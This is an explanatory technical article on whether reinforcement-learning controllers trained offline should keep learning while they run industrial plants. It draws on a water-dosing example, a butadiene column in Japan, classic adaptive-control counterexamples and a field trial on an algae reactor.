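# Fine-tuning offline-trained controllers on live industrial plants

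## How a plant is controlled, and what changes when its controller keeps learning

Chemical works, water plants and power stations run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, flows and pressures, and computers compare the measurements with targets and adjust valves and pumps in response. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that link measurement to action. In reinforcement learning, a program instead works out from data which actions earn the highest long-run score. The resulting rule for turning plant measurements into control actions is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network.

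Engineers train a policy offline, on stored records or a simulator, before it controls a plant. Once it is running the plant, new data arrive every few minutes, and engineers can either freeze the policy or let a program keep updating its parameters with those data. The second option is fine-tuning in service. Engineers disagree about whether to allow it and under what restrictions, and much of the disagreement stems from how plants are built and how slowly they produce evidence.

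### From the valve to the control room

At the lowest level of a plant's control system, sensors measure physical quantities, such as the pressure on a filter, and actuators, such as valves and motors, change the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and sends the actuator a command. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for these control loops.

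Most low-level controllers use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm. Its output is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and an engineer tunes the weights. PID loops can also be nested. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a reactor where an outer loop controls the reactor temperature by choosing a temperature setpoint for the surrounding jacket, and an inner loop holds the jacket at that setpoint. A PID loop contains no explicit limit on the reactor temperature, so engineers can enforce one only indirectly, through tuning.

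A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the control loops across a site. Its supervisory computer sends setpoints to controllers around the plant and collects their data. Many of these controllers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that run the PID loops locally, so a single fault disrupts less of the plant.

Some plants add model predictive control (MPC) above the PID loops. MPC uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of different sequences of moves, picks the sequence with the best forecast that stays within every stated limit, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. It is a strong alternative to any learned policy. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) cites a polyethylene producer that cut the time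 needed to switch products by 25 to 50% with MPC and real-time optimisation.

Operators watch all this on screens. They change setpoints, and they can override an automatic controller by replacing its action or taking manual control. Alarms alert them to abnormal readings. Interlocks act without operator input. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that designers often keep this system independent of ordinary control, so that a failure there does not disable it. It guards only against hazards that someone identified beforehand, so a policy that wastes chemicals or slowly fouls a filter may never trip it.

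A learned policy usually belongs at the supervisory level, where it chooses setpoints and the PID loops hold them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) recommends this arrangement for well-understood processes, because proven controllers then maintain stability. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example in the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every three minutes, a policy decides whether each heat source runs and at which of two temperature setpoints. The PLC still sequences the pumps and valves. If the buffer tank's temperature leaves the 45 to 85 °C range in production mode, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

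Official advice is more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine government agencies led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop and to keep a way back to conventional or manual control. Its table of AI uses at each plant level lists fault detection, maintenance forecasts, advice to operators and, for local controllers, lightweight models trained in advance. The table does not include a controller that keeps learning while it chooses setpoints.

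### A dosing problem in symbols

The example used throughout is a water plant, and all its figures are illustrative. The plant adds 30 mg/L of coagulant, a chemical that makes particles in river water clump together so a filter can catch them. A policy sets the dose every 5 minutes, and the first effect appears 30 minutes later. The plant's operating reward rises with the amount of water treated and falls with chemical use, energy use and wear. It averages 100 a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The turbidity (cloudiness) of the filtered water must stay below 0.30 NTU, the standard turbidity unit.

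Although the delay is realistic, the pace of decisions is unrealistic. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied a real drinking-water plant where changing the dose alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but the dosing rate typically changes no more than once a day.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t$ | The plant's condition at decision $t$, in enough detail to predict what follows | River turbidity, water temperature, filter pressure, recent doses |
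| Action | $a_t$ | What the policy chooses | The dose setpoint |
| Reward | $r_t$ | The score for one step | Value of treated water minus costs over 5 minutes |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | A number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | 0.99, say |
| Policy | $\pi$ | The rule from state to action | A neural network |
| Value function | $V(s)$ or $Q(s,a)$ | Expected discounted reward from a state, or from an action taken in it | What 34 mg/L now is worth over the coming hours |
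| Constraint cost | $c_t$ | A number that records violations | 1 if turbidity is 0.30 or more, otherwise 0 |

The discount factor matters because it sets how much weight delayed rewards keep. A dose takes effect six decisions later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward at that distance keeps 53% of its weight, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it keeps 94%. In the Darmstadt network a full daily cycle of electricity prices lasts 480 decisions, so even with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward one day away keeps less than 1% of its weight. The policy there failed to exploit price swings, and Lademann and colleagues name the discount factor as one likely cause, along with missing forecasts and the weighting of the reward.

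The constrained control problem is to find the policy that earns the most reward while it keeps violations within a budget $\kappa$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le \kappa .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and a plant with several limits has one such constraint for each. Because the constraint applies only to the average, it permits long runs of violations. If the budget allows one violation a day, ignoring discounting, a policy can meet it by having no violations for 99 days and then letting cloudy water through for 100 decisions in a row, which is more than eight hours. Bloor and colleagues call this kind of guarantee statistical safety and judge it insufficient for most engineering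 systems, which typically need their limits to hold at every step, both during and after learning. A stricter version bounds the probability of a violation at each step. If that bound is zero, $c_t$ must always be zero, and the policy needs to preserve some constraint margin, the distance between the measured turbidity and 0.30.

### Offline training and thin data

A simulator, one of the two sources for offline training, lets a policy try anything, but a good one is expensive to build and its remaining errors pass into the policy. The Darmstadt team calibrated its simulator until accumulated energy use over two days came within 6% of the measured figure for electricity and 5% for gas. In simulation, the policy cut operating costs to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. On the real network, it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply temperature fell short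 by 3.5 K, compared with 1.1 K under the rule-based controller. The real trials lasted only three days each and began from different conditions, so they can't show which controller was cheaper, but the policy did not reproduce its simulated saving of 18%.

Plant records contain no simulator error, but they cover few of the possible actions. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state. Years of records may therefore show thousands of doses near 30 mg/L in clear water and none at 45 mg/L.

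That gap does active harm in methods that learn a value function. To estimate the value of an action, the training program adds the reward that followed to the value of the best action available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers all doses, including those the plant has never used. Suppose every dose is really worth about 100, and the network's estimates are off by 1 for familiar doses and by up to 15 in either direction for unfamiliar ones. The maximum will tend to pick an unfamiliar dose that the network overestimates, at perhaps 115. The update then copies that false value back to the previous state, then to the one before it. During learning on a live plant, the policy would try the dose, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate. Learning only from stored records can't correct the error this way, and Durkin and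 colleagues describe the result as a policy that exploits value that does not exist.

Conservative Q-learning addresses this problem by lowering its value estimates for actions absent from the records, and implicit Q-learning does so by never evaluating them. Both keep the policy close to what earlier controllers did, which is safer but adds no information about those missing actions. Implicit Q-learning has other problems. In a simulated polymer reactor, Durkin and colleagues found that their offline-trained baselines could settle away from the setpoint and perform worse as they neared it.

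The data can be sparse for some states as well as for some actions. Storms, start-ups and equipment faults are rare, so a policy's response to them may be based on few examples or none.

### The fine-tuning loop

Fine-tuning in service promises to fill these gaps and to follow a plant that changes. It runs as a loop:

1. Act. The policy reads the state and chooses a dose.
2. Record. A program stores the state, the dose, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer, the store of past experience.
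3. Update. A learning algorithm draws on the buffer to adjust the policy's parameters. The adjusted version is a candidate.
4. Check. Engineers or software compare the candidate with the incumbent controller, meaning whatever is in charge now: a person, a conventional controller or an earlier policy.
5. Release. The candidate takes over, and the engineers keep the old version for a possible rollback.

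Some designs release each update as soon as it is made. The water-plant system that Janjua and colleagues built changes its parameters after each new reading and uses them for the next one, with no step in between. That was harmless in their study because the system only predicted sensor values on replayed logs. If a controller worked the same way, every faulty update would immediately affect the dosing pump. Other designs update in batches. Bloor and colleagues describe a pH controller for open algae reactors that its developers trained offline and then fine-tuned daily.

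The most important setting for the update is the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move in response to each batch of data. Testing learning rates on the live plant is often too risky or too slow. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built stand-in models from the logs of a water-treatment pilot in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which has no simulator. Their neural-network models tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. Models that chained together recorded transitions ran realistically for much longer and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. This study too tested only prediction, not control of the plant, so it does not show whether the method would find a safe learning rate for a controller.

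### Dead time and slow evidence

The plant's dead time is the 30 minutes between a change of dose and its first visible effect. If turbidity starts to climb and a policy adds 2 mg/L at every decision, it will have raised the dose six times, from 30 to 42 mg/L, before the first increase shows up in any measurement. The effects of the other five will not have appeared yet, and the plant may already be overdosing.

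Dead time also complicates learning. A reading at noon reflects doses given at 11:30 or earlier, so a program that attributes it to the noon dose will misjudge that dose's effect. The usual fix is to include recent doses in the state. Some effects take far longer to appear. At the plant that Janjua and colleagues studied, too much coagulant can reduce the filter's efficiency over months, and a reward computed at the end of the day does not capture that loss.

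The data also accumulate slowly. A simulator can run through years of operation in the time a real plant, at one decision every 5 minutes, takes to produce a day's 288 readings. Those readings are far from independent, because river water at 12:05 is much like river water at noon. If successive readings have correlation $\rho$, and the correlation fades geometrically with the time between readings, then $n$ readings estimate an average about as well as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.95$, a day's 288 readings are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

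Faster sensors don't help much. Janjua and colleagues had 480 sensor values every second, or over 31 million observations in a year, but a year includes only one spring thaw. An operator faces the same problem with the daily reward in the dosing example. Even if days were independent, an average over 25 of them would have a standard error of 2 points, so a real loss of two points could look like chance after nearly a month of operation.

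### What engineers can restrict

Restrictions can apply to the action, to the update or to the choice of which policy is in charge.

Software limits the policy's actions before they reach the plant. Operating limits might keep the dose between 20 and 45 mg/L, and a move limit caps how much the dose can change at each decision. Neither limit depends on the policy's parameters, so both hold even after an update has ruined the policy. But a ruined policy can still perform badly within them. For example, a dose stuck at 20 mg/L breaks neither limit and could still let cloudy water through.

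Update limits, such as a trust region, restrict how far each new policy can move from the previous one. But small changes can add up over weeks, and a policy that would have mishandled a storm before a small update will probably still mishandle it afterwards.

Controlling which policy runs the plant still lets the learning algorithm produce candidate policies while the incumbent keeps dosing. Each candidate then waits for evidence or for a person's approval. But while it waits, it gathers no plant data about its own choices, and the existing records may contain no useful data about the choices on which it disagrees with the incumbent.

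The Darmstadt network combined two of these. The policy could choose from only a few setpoints and had to run each combined heat and power unit for at least three hours, and the rule-based controller took over when temperatures went outside their limits. The policy's parameters did not change in service. Lademann and colleagues think online learning there is feasible, but only with methods that explore safely and learn from far less data.

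## The case for not letting the controller learn in service

The Darmstadt team froze its policy before it began controlling the heating network. The most cautious position is to do this in every case: train the policy offline, test it, freeze its parameters, and replace it only with another policy that has gone through the same process.

The main argument is that a test result covers only the version of the policy that was tested. Suppose engineers at the dosing plant run a policy through 300 independent simulated storms, and it keeps turbidity below 0.30 NTU in every one. If the true chance of failure per storm were $p$, the chance of 300 successes would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the policy fails in fewer than about 1% of such storms. (In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without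 a failure.) If they freeze the policy, that figure still applies next month. If a program updates the policy every 5 minutes, it will produce 288 new versions in the first day, and the engineers will have tested none of them.

A neural network's responses to clear water and to a storm depend on the same parameters, so an update computed from a week without storms can change both. Most small updates probably leave most behaviour intact, but engineers need another test to confirm it.

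Freezing the policy also makes operating experience more useful. A thousand hours without trouble are evidence about the next hour only if the same policy is still running. Operators can learn how a fixed policy behaves, and after an incident engineers can replay the measurements through the exact version that was running. If the policy changes daily, operators' expectations may be out of date without any visible sign.

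### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The main industrial example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column runs on waste heat from other processes, and steam makes up any shortfall. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Earlier attempts to automate the job with MPC and with fixed rules had failed, according to *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation from the control-system supplier Yokogawa.

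Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* is the fullest account of the project and draws on a conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa sponsored the article, hosted the conference, and supplied the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

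The engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy there. Training took about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president. The engineers then checked the policy's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. When they couldn't explain a behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

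For the next six months the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would have been about 17,500 decisions. Control Global does not report how many the operators rejected, a figure that would have shown how much the review achieved.

The policy got direct control of the valves only after that. Rule-based limits constrained its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control. The team was aiming for 30 days. The policy ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. There were no manual takeovers and no off-specification product during the run.

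The review had not made the policy fully predictable to operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say operators have since become comfortable with it and have learned new techniques by watching it. That fits the argument for a fixed policy, since operators had time to get used to behaviour that wasn't being changed by further learning.

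After the shutdown, the trial continued through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, and Sakura reports more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa (2023) specifies that the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use.

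These results are good evidence that an offline-trained policy can outperform operators adjusting valves by hand. But they come from the supplier and its customer, and they don't show whether learning in service would have saved more steam, because they include no comparison with a policy that kept learning. The first run was also short for a safety claim. By the same rule of 3, and assuming a constant failure rate, 840 hours without a failure means the true rate could have been as high as one failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. Four years would be much stronger evidence if the same policy had run throughout.

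### Whether the column's policy ever changed

Yokogawa revised the controller at least once. According to the company's case study, a more stable version started work in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa based the revision on how the first version behaved in operation and on data analyses from ENEOS Materials. When the case study appeared, the plant's staff were building another version and planned to return to the current one if the new one did not work. They also hoped to narrow the variation in the column level from about ±5% to about ±2%.

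Other accounts from Yokogawa are hard to reconcile with this. According to the 2023 announcement, the policy stayed in use, unchanged, after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports that it restarted after a shutdown without retraining. Chai lists zero model changes but also states that the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification in its second year. Some of these statements may refer to different shutdowns.

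Loose use of the word "learning" could explain more of the conflict. A policy with fixed parameters still responds to new measurements with new actions, as a PID loop does, and promotional writers can easily call that adaptation. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as constantly learning, but their four-step process goes from two years of plant history to a generated simulator, then to training, then to delivery of a finished model. None of these accounts describes a program that updated the policy from live data while it controlled the column. Most likely, engineers replaced one frozen policy with another. The number of versions that have run since April 2022 has not been disclosed.

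Yokogawa has since made the technology a standard part of CENTUM, its DCS. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced on 17 November that the new release would include AI functions as standard and go on sale two days later. According to the title, the release supports "AI control" but has "AI estimation" built in. In the summary of the announcement, Yokogawa does not specify whether a policy keeps learning once it controls a plant.

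Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) describes a control block inside the controller that already runs the plant's ordinary loops. This source is a machine-written news summary published without human review, so it deserves some caution. The block calculates commands from a model that FKDPP has trained on a simulator, and the plant's owner evaluates the model before commissioning. This is the Yokkaichi procedure offered as a standard product, and the summary doesn't mention learning in service. It also reports preliminary reductions of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the solvent that removes acid gases) and about 5% in electricity at an Aramco gas plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP policies work together.

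### Offline training without a good simulator

Yokkaichi had a simulator good enough to train on. Two other projects relied on plant records, and both improved on the existing control.

*Controlling Partially Observed Industrial System Based on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a paste thickener at a copper mine. A thickener is a large tank in which solids settle out of a slurry, and the controller must keep the concentration of the paste leaving the bottom close to a target. Sensors measure only part of what happens inside. The researchers designed a PID controller, ran it to collect data, and trained a policy solely on those records. Their algorithm, temporal batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions resembling those in the data. On the real thickener, the policy cut the tracking error by more than 12%.

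The data came from planned experiments run with the PID controller. Engineers can therefore freeze the policy and still experiment on the plant, using a controller they already understand.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers a building where engineers lacked both a reliable simulator and plentiful records. The researchers compensated by structuring a neural network around the physical links within the server room and requiring its predictions to satisfy time-reversal symmetry, a regularity of the underlying physical laws. Building in this physics left the model less to learn, so it needed less data. The resulting policy controlled air-cooling units in a working data centre during 2,000 hours of experiments, saving 14 to 21% of cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating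 constraint. Since cooling takes 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, this would reduce total energy use by roughly 4 to 8%.

Two thousand hours is less than three months. With no violations in that time, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about one every 28 days, again assuming a constant rate. The result is therefore encouraging about energy but much less conclusive about safety. Successful deployments are also more likely to be published than failures, and offline training can fall short of expectations, as it did with the frozen policy at Darmstadt.

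### The warning from adaptive control

Control engineers had a version of this argument forty years ago. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains, the numbers that set how strongly it responds, while it runs. By 1980 theorists had proved several such designs stable, provided the plant had the same mathematical form as the designer's model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then showed how badly the designs could fail when that condition did not hold, first at a 1982 conference and later in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

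In their best-known example, the designer believes that the output $y$ responds to the control signal $u$ according to $\dot y=-y+2u$, where the dot means rate of change. The output should follow a reference model, $\dot y_m=-3y_m+3r$, where $r$ is the target signal. The controller is

$$u=k_r r-k_y y .$$

If the designer's model were right, $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=1$ would give a perfect match. The controller doesn't know these values, so it adjusts the gains in proportion to the error $e=y-y_m$:

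$$\dot k_r=-\gamma e r,\qquad \dot k_y=\gamma e y,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. The real plant has an additional, much faster response that the model omits. It dies away about 15 times as quickly as the main one and looks negligible. With it included, the loop at fixed gains has the characteristic equation

$$s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458k_y=0 .$$

For positive $k_y$, the loop is stable only if $31\times259$ exceeds $229+458k_y$, which means $k_y$ must stay below about 17. A controller frozen at $k_y=1$ would be stable, with a 17-fold margin. Rohrs and colleagues gave the adaptive controller the target $r=0.3+1.85\sin(16.1t)$. At that frequency the real plant lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction meant to push the output down pushes it up instead. The gain $k_y$ climbed past the limit and the loop became unstable. A constant target with a small oscillating disturbance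 could also destabilize the loop, by making the gains drift slowly.

Karl Åström replied in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983) that the trouble arose because the signals in the example excited the loop at a frequency where the model was wrong and supplied too little information at the lower frequencies where it was right. Slowly varying targets and suitable filters would avoid much of the problem. In *Instability Analysis and Improvement of Robustness of Adaptive Control* (1984), Ioannou and Kokotovic added a leakage term, $-\sigma k_y$, to the adaptation rule, giving $\dot k_y=\gamma e y-\sigma k_y$. This term keeps pulling the gain back towards zero. Other remedies stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or put fixed bounds on the gains.

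These replies answered the claim that adaptive control was unusable, and engineers have since flown adaptive controllers successfully in flight tests. The remedies have drawbacks, though. Leakage leaves some tracking error even when the model is correct. A cap of 10 on $k_y$ would keep it well below 17, but to choose that cap, the designer needs some knowledge of the fast dynamics left out of the model. Some industrial controllers tune themselves only on request and then hold their gains fixed.

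Dead time can cause the same reversal in the dosing plant. If the dose rises and falls in a 60-minute cycle, the 30-minute delay means turbidity is lowest when the dose is also lowest. A learning program that ignored the delay would wrongly estimate that less coagulant gives clearer water. Engineers can correct for this delay because they know about it, but there may be others they don't know about, and they have no simple formula for calculating a limit like 17 for a neural network with thousands of parameters. However, a policy that changes once a day and only chooses setpoints for stable PID loops gives people far more time to intervene than Rohrs's continuously changing gains did.

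### When the plant changes instead

A test result applies to a particular policy running on a particular plant, and the plant can change even when the policy is frozen. Filters age, feedstock varies and maintenance crews replace pumps. If the dosing plant receives a batch of coagulant that is 15% weaker, a dose of 30 mg/L has the effect of 25.5 mg/L at full strength. A frozen policy may raise the dose once turbidity climbs, if its training covered that situation. But the 300 simulated storms used full-strength coagulant, so the 1% figure no longer applies, even though the policy's parameters have not changed.

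Engineers can prepare for some of this by training the controller on simulator variants that cover the changes they anticipate, such as weak coagulant and worn filters. Hasegawa's article describes FKDPP as robust, in contrast to conventional models that staff must continuously update, but Yokogawa put a revised policy into service within three months of the start of the 35-day run.

The usual remedy is to retrain offline at intervals, but this brings back the original difficulty each time. The retrained policy has no service record, so engineers must judge it from the same limited evidence as any other update, and formal change approval adds further delay. Retraining every year may leave the policy out of date for months, while retraining every night on the day's data is effectively fine-tuning in service, and the result depends on the check each candidate must pass before release.

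At Yokkaichi, the first policy spent six months making recommendations for operators to enter by hand. Its replacement went into service less than ten weeks after the first run ended, with a plant shutdown in between, so there was no time for another six-month review. Yokogawa's case study does not describe what tests the replacement passed.

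## The case for learning in service, and the field trials behind it

The strongest argument against freezing a controller, and the starting point for fine-tuning it in service, is that the plant keeps changing after training ends. Engineers can foresee some changes, such as weak coagulant or a worn filter, and add them to a simulator. No instrument directly measures others. Janjua and colleagues list several that affect their water plant. The river's turbidity depends on its constantly eroding bed and on the winter's snow buildup across the watershed. Its chemistry can shift when farmers upstream change their practices, and a fire in the town can suddenly raise demand. Measuring every such cause would be impractical, and a longer record of the plant's sensor readings would only partly make up for the missing measurements.

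Suppose that every sensor at the dosing plant reads the same on two mornings, but the water needs 28 mg/L on the first and 36 mg/L on the second because of runoff that no sensor detects. A frozen policy has to choose the same dose both times. If the two kinds of morning are equally common in the records, training will tend to settle near 32 mg/L, which is wrong for both. A program that keeps updating the policy can't detect the runoff either. But runoff may last for weeks, so the program can use recent results to estimate which kind of water is arriving and adjust the dose, which researchers call tracking.

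Other plants drift because their catalysts lose activity, or because a culture of algae behaves differently in April than in November. A policy can also be wrong from its first day because its simulator was inaccurate. Lademann and colleagues could measure the gap between simulation and reality only on the real Darmstadt network.

Learning in service can update a controller's model instead of its policy. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which reinforcement learning keeps correcting the model inside a model predictive controller, for example as a catalyst deactivates, while the controller still computes the control moves.

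### When tracking pays

Tracking has a cost, because a learning program responds to noise as well as to real change. A simple model of the dosing plant shows the trade-off. Let the best dose wander from day to day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L. Each night a program estimates the best dose from that day's results, with an error of standard deviation 3 mg/L, and moves the policy's dose a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the estimate. In the long run the mean squared error of the dose is

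$$\frac{q+\alpha^{2}r}{\alpha(2-\alpha)},$$

where $q=0.25$ is the variance of the daily drift and $r=9$ is the variance of the nightly estimate. With $\alpha=0.15$, the typical error is 1.3 mg/L. With $\alpha=0.9$ the policy chases noise and the error rises to 2.8 mg/L. With $\alpha=0.01$ it moves too slowly to keep up, and the error is 3.6 mg/L.

A frozen policy's mean squared error grows by $q$ every day. If the frozen policy and the learning policy both start at the right dose, the frozen one is more accurate for the first five days. By day 30 its typical error is 2.7 mg/L, about twice that of the learning policy at $\alpha=0.15$. But if the river stopped drifting on the first day, the frozen policy would stay exactly right, while nightly learning would add an error of about 0.9 mg/L.

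The case for learning in service therefore depends on how fast the plant drifts compared with how quickly its data reveal the drift. The model also favors learning because it assumes that the best dose can be worked out from a day's results, which is hard if the policy has barely varied the dose.

### A prediction test on an Alberta water plant

Janjua and colleagues compared frozen and learning versions of their sensor-predicting network on the plant's logs. Each prediction was a discounted sum of a single sensor's future readings, with a horizon of about 100 readings set by the discount factor. The inputs were 185 sensor values, a running average of each, and a code for the plant's operating mode, since readings taken while the plant cleans its filters are very different from those taken during normal production.

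In the first test, the researchers trained a network on four days of data from November 2022 and tested it on the fifth. The frozen network predicted well. As they point out, this is unsurprising because the weather had not changed and sensor fouling takes weeks to show up in the data.

The second test left more time for conditions to change. The researchers trained on 1 to 23 November, used the next week to choose a learning rate, and tested on 1 to 7 December. They kept only one reading every 10 seconds, so the networks now predicted about 17 minutes ahead. Both the frozen and the learning networks started far from the correct values for the two quantities the researchers plotted, the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the filter membrane. Unlike the frozen network, the learning network closed the gap early in the week and stayed close.

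Both tests fit the simple model, in which freezing a network becomes harmful only after a few days. They also support offline training, because networks first trained on the records did much better than networks that started from scratch.

But the comparison covers only the extremes, a network that updated after every reading and one that had learned nothing since 23 November. Retraining each night or each week might have worked nearly as well, and Janjua and colleagues themselves cite the cooling of commercial buildings as a case where one batch of learning a day is enough. If the frozen network's error was mostly a constant offset, it could have been corrected without any retraining by shifting the forecasts by the latest prediction error, as MPC software commonly does.

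Prediction is also easier to correct than control. The network's predictions don't affect the river's temperature, so every reading gives an unbiased measure of the network's error, whereas a controller that changes the dose also changes the data it learns from next.

### The algae reactor at Almería

*Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning* (Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented field trial of fine-tuning in service discussed here, in which a learning policy controlled an outdoor reactor near the University of Almería in Spain. A paddlewheel drives a shallow culture of microalgae around the reactor's two 50-metre channels. The algae take up carbon dioxide as they photosynthesise, which raises the pH, and injecting more carbon dioxide lowers it. Every 10 seconds the policy sets an injection rate between 0 and 10 litres a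 minute to hold the pH at 8.

Sunlight, the air injected to remove excess oxygen, and the fresh liquid that technicians add after a harvest all disturb the pH. The right action also depends on the concentration of algae, which the plant can't measure online. The argument for learning applies here because the process is alive and changes, and one of its important variables is hidden.

The researchers used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the value of each action, and the actor is the policy, which training shifts towards actions with higher estimated value. The policy's inputs include the weather, the flows, the time of day, the current pH error and the accumulated error. A PID loop uses the accumulated error to remove a persistent offset, so even a frozen version of this policy could compensate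 for some drift.

The reward was

$$r=-\log(e^{2}+\epsilon),$$

where $e$ is the pH error and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The records came from a PID controller that already kept the error small. Under an ordinary squared-error reward, shrinking an error from 0.1 to 0.01 would add only about 0.01 to the reward, which gives the algorithm little to learn from. With the logarithm it adds about 4.6. The logarithm also stops a large jump, such as one from a sensor recalibration, from dominating the training.

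Offline training ran for 4,000 epochs, or rounds of training, on the PID records. Once the policy was controlling the plant, a program stored its experience during the day and trained it for 50 more epochs each night at 23:59. Gil and colleagues kept this nightly training short because too many updates could destabilise the policy. New experience gradually replaced the PID records in the replay buffer. The updated policy took over the next day, and the published procedure includes no step comparing it with the previous version.

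#### What fine-tuning added in simulation

Before the field trial, the researchers compared three controllers on a simulator of the reactor. The training data came from two simulated days of PID control with April weather. They tested all three controllers on the same three days of weather from November 2023.

| Controller | Accumulated pH error | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2,339.1 | 302.4 |
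| Offline-trained policy, frozen | 2,276.9 | 149.5 |
| Offline-trained policy, fine-tuned nightly | 2,162.0 | 140.3 |

Control effort here is the sum of the changes in the injection rate, so a lower figure means smoother control. The fine-tuned policy's error was 8% below the PID controller's and 5% below the frozen policy's. Its control effort was 54% below the PID controller's. Gil and colleagues report that it was also 7% below the frozen policy's, but the figures in the table work out to 6%.

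Fine-tuning mainly made the control more accurate, since offline training had already made it smooth. The error fell by 177 points, and fine-tuning accounted for 115 of them, or about two-thirds. The effort fell by 162 points, but fine-tuning accounted for only 9.

The journal version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), adds conventional MPC to the comparison. The fine-tuned policy's error was 6% lower than the MPC's, and its effort was 11% lower. Together with the table, these figures imply that the frozen policy's error was only about 1% below the MPC's, so most of the gain in accuracy over MPC also came from fine-tuning.

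The 5% may understate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the first update came only at the end of the first day. If the error was spread evenly over the three days, the improvement on the other two was nearer 8%. But the figure is more likely to overstate the benefit. A policy trained on two April days and tested in November has plenty to correct, and engineers with a year of records could train their initial policy on more data. Two more days of experience also doubled the policy's total data, so some of the gain may have come from having more data rather than newer data. Testing a frozen policy trained on four days would have separated the two explanations. Gil and colleagues also give only one result for each controller, although training from different random parameters can produce noticeably different policies.

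#### Eight days on the real reactor

For the field trial, the researchers trained a new policy on four non-consecutive days of PID data from the real reactor. The policy then ran the reactor from 21 to 28 June 2025, with nightly updates, in hotter and brighter weather than in the training data.

The largest pH deviation was 0.27 on the PID days and 0.11 under the policy. The 0.11 deviation occurred on the fifth day, during a long addition of fresh liquid, and the largest in the last three days was 0.08. The first two days were a weekend without harvesting and had similar conditions. The pH overshot its target at the start of the first day and overshot much less on the second, after one update. Gil and colleagues attribute these improvements to fine-tuning.

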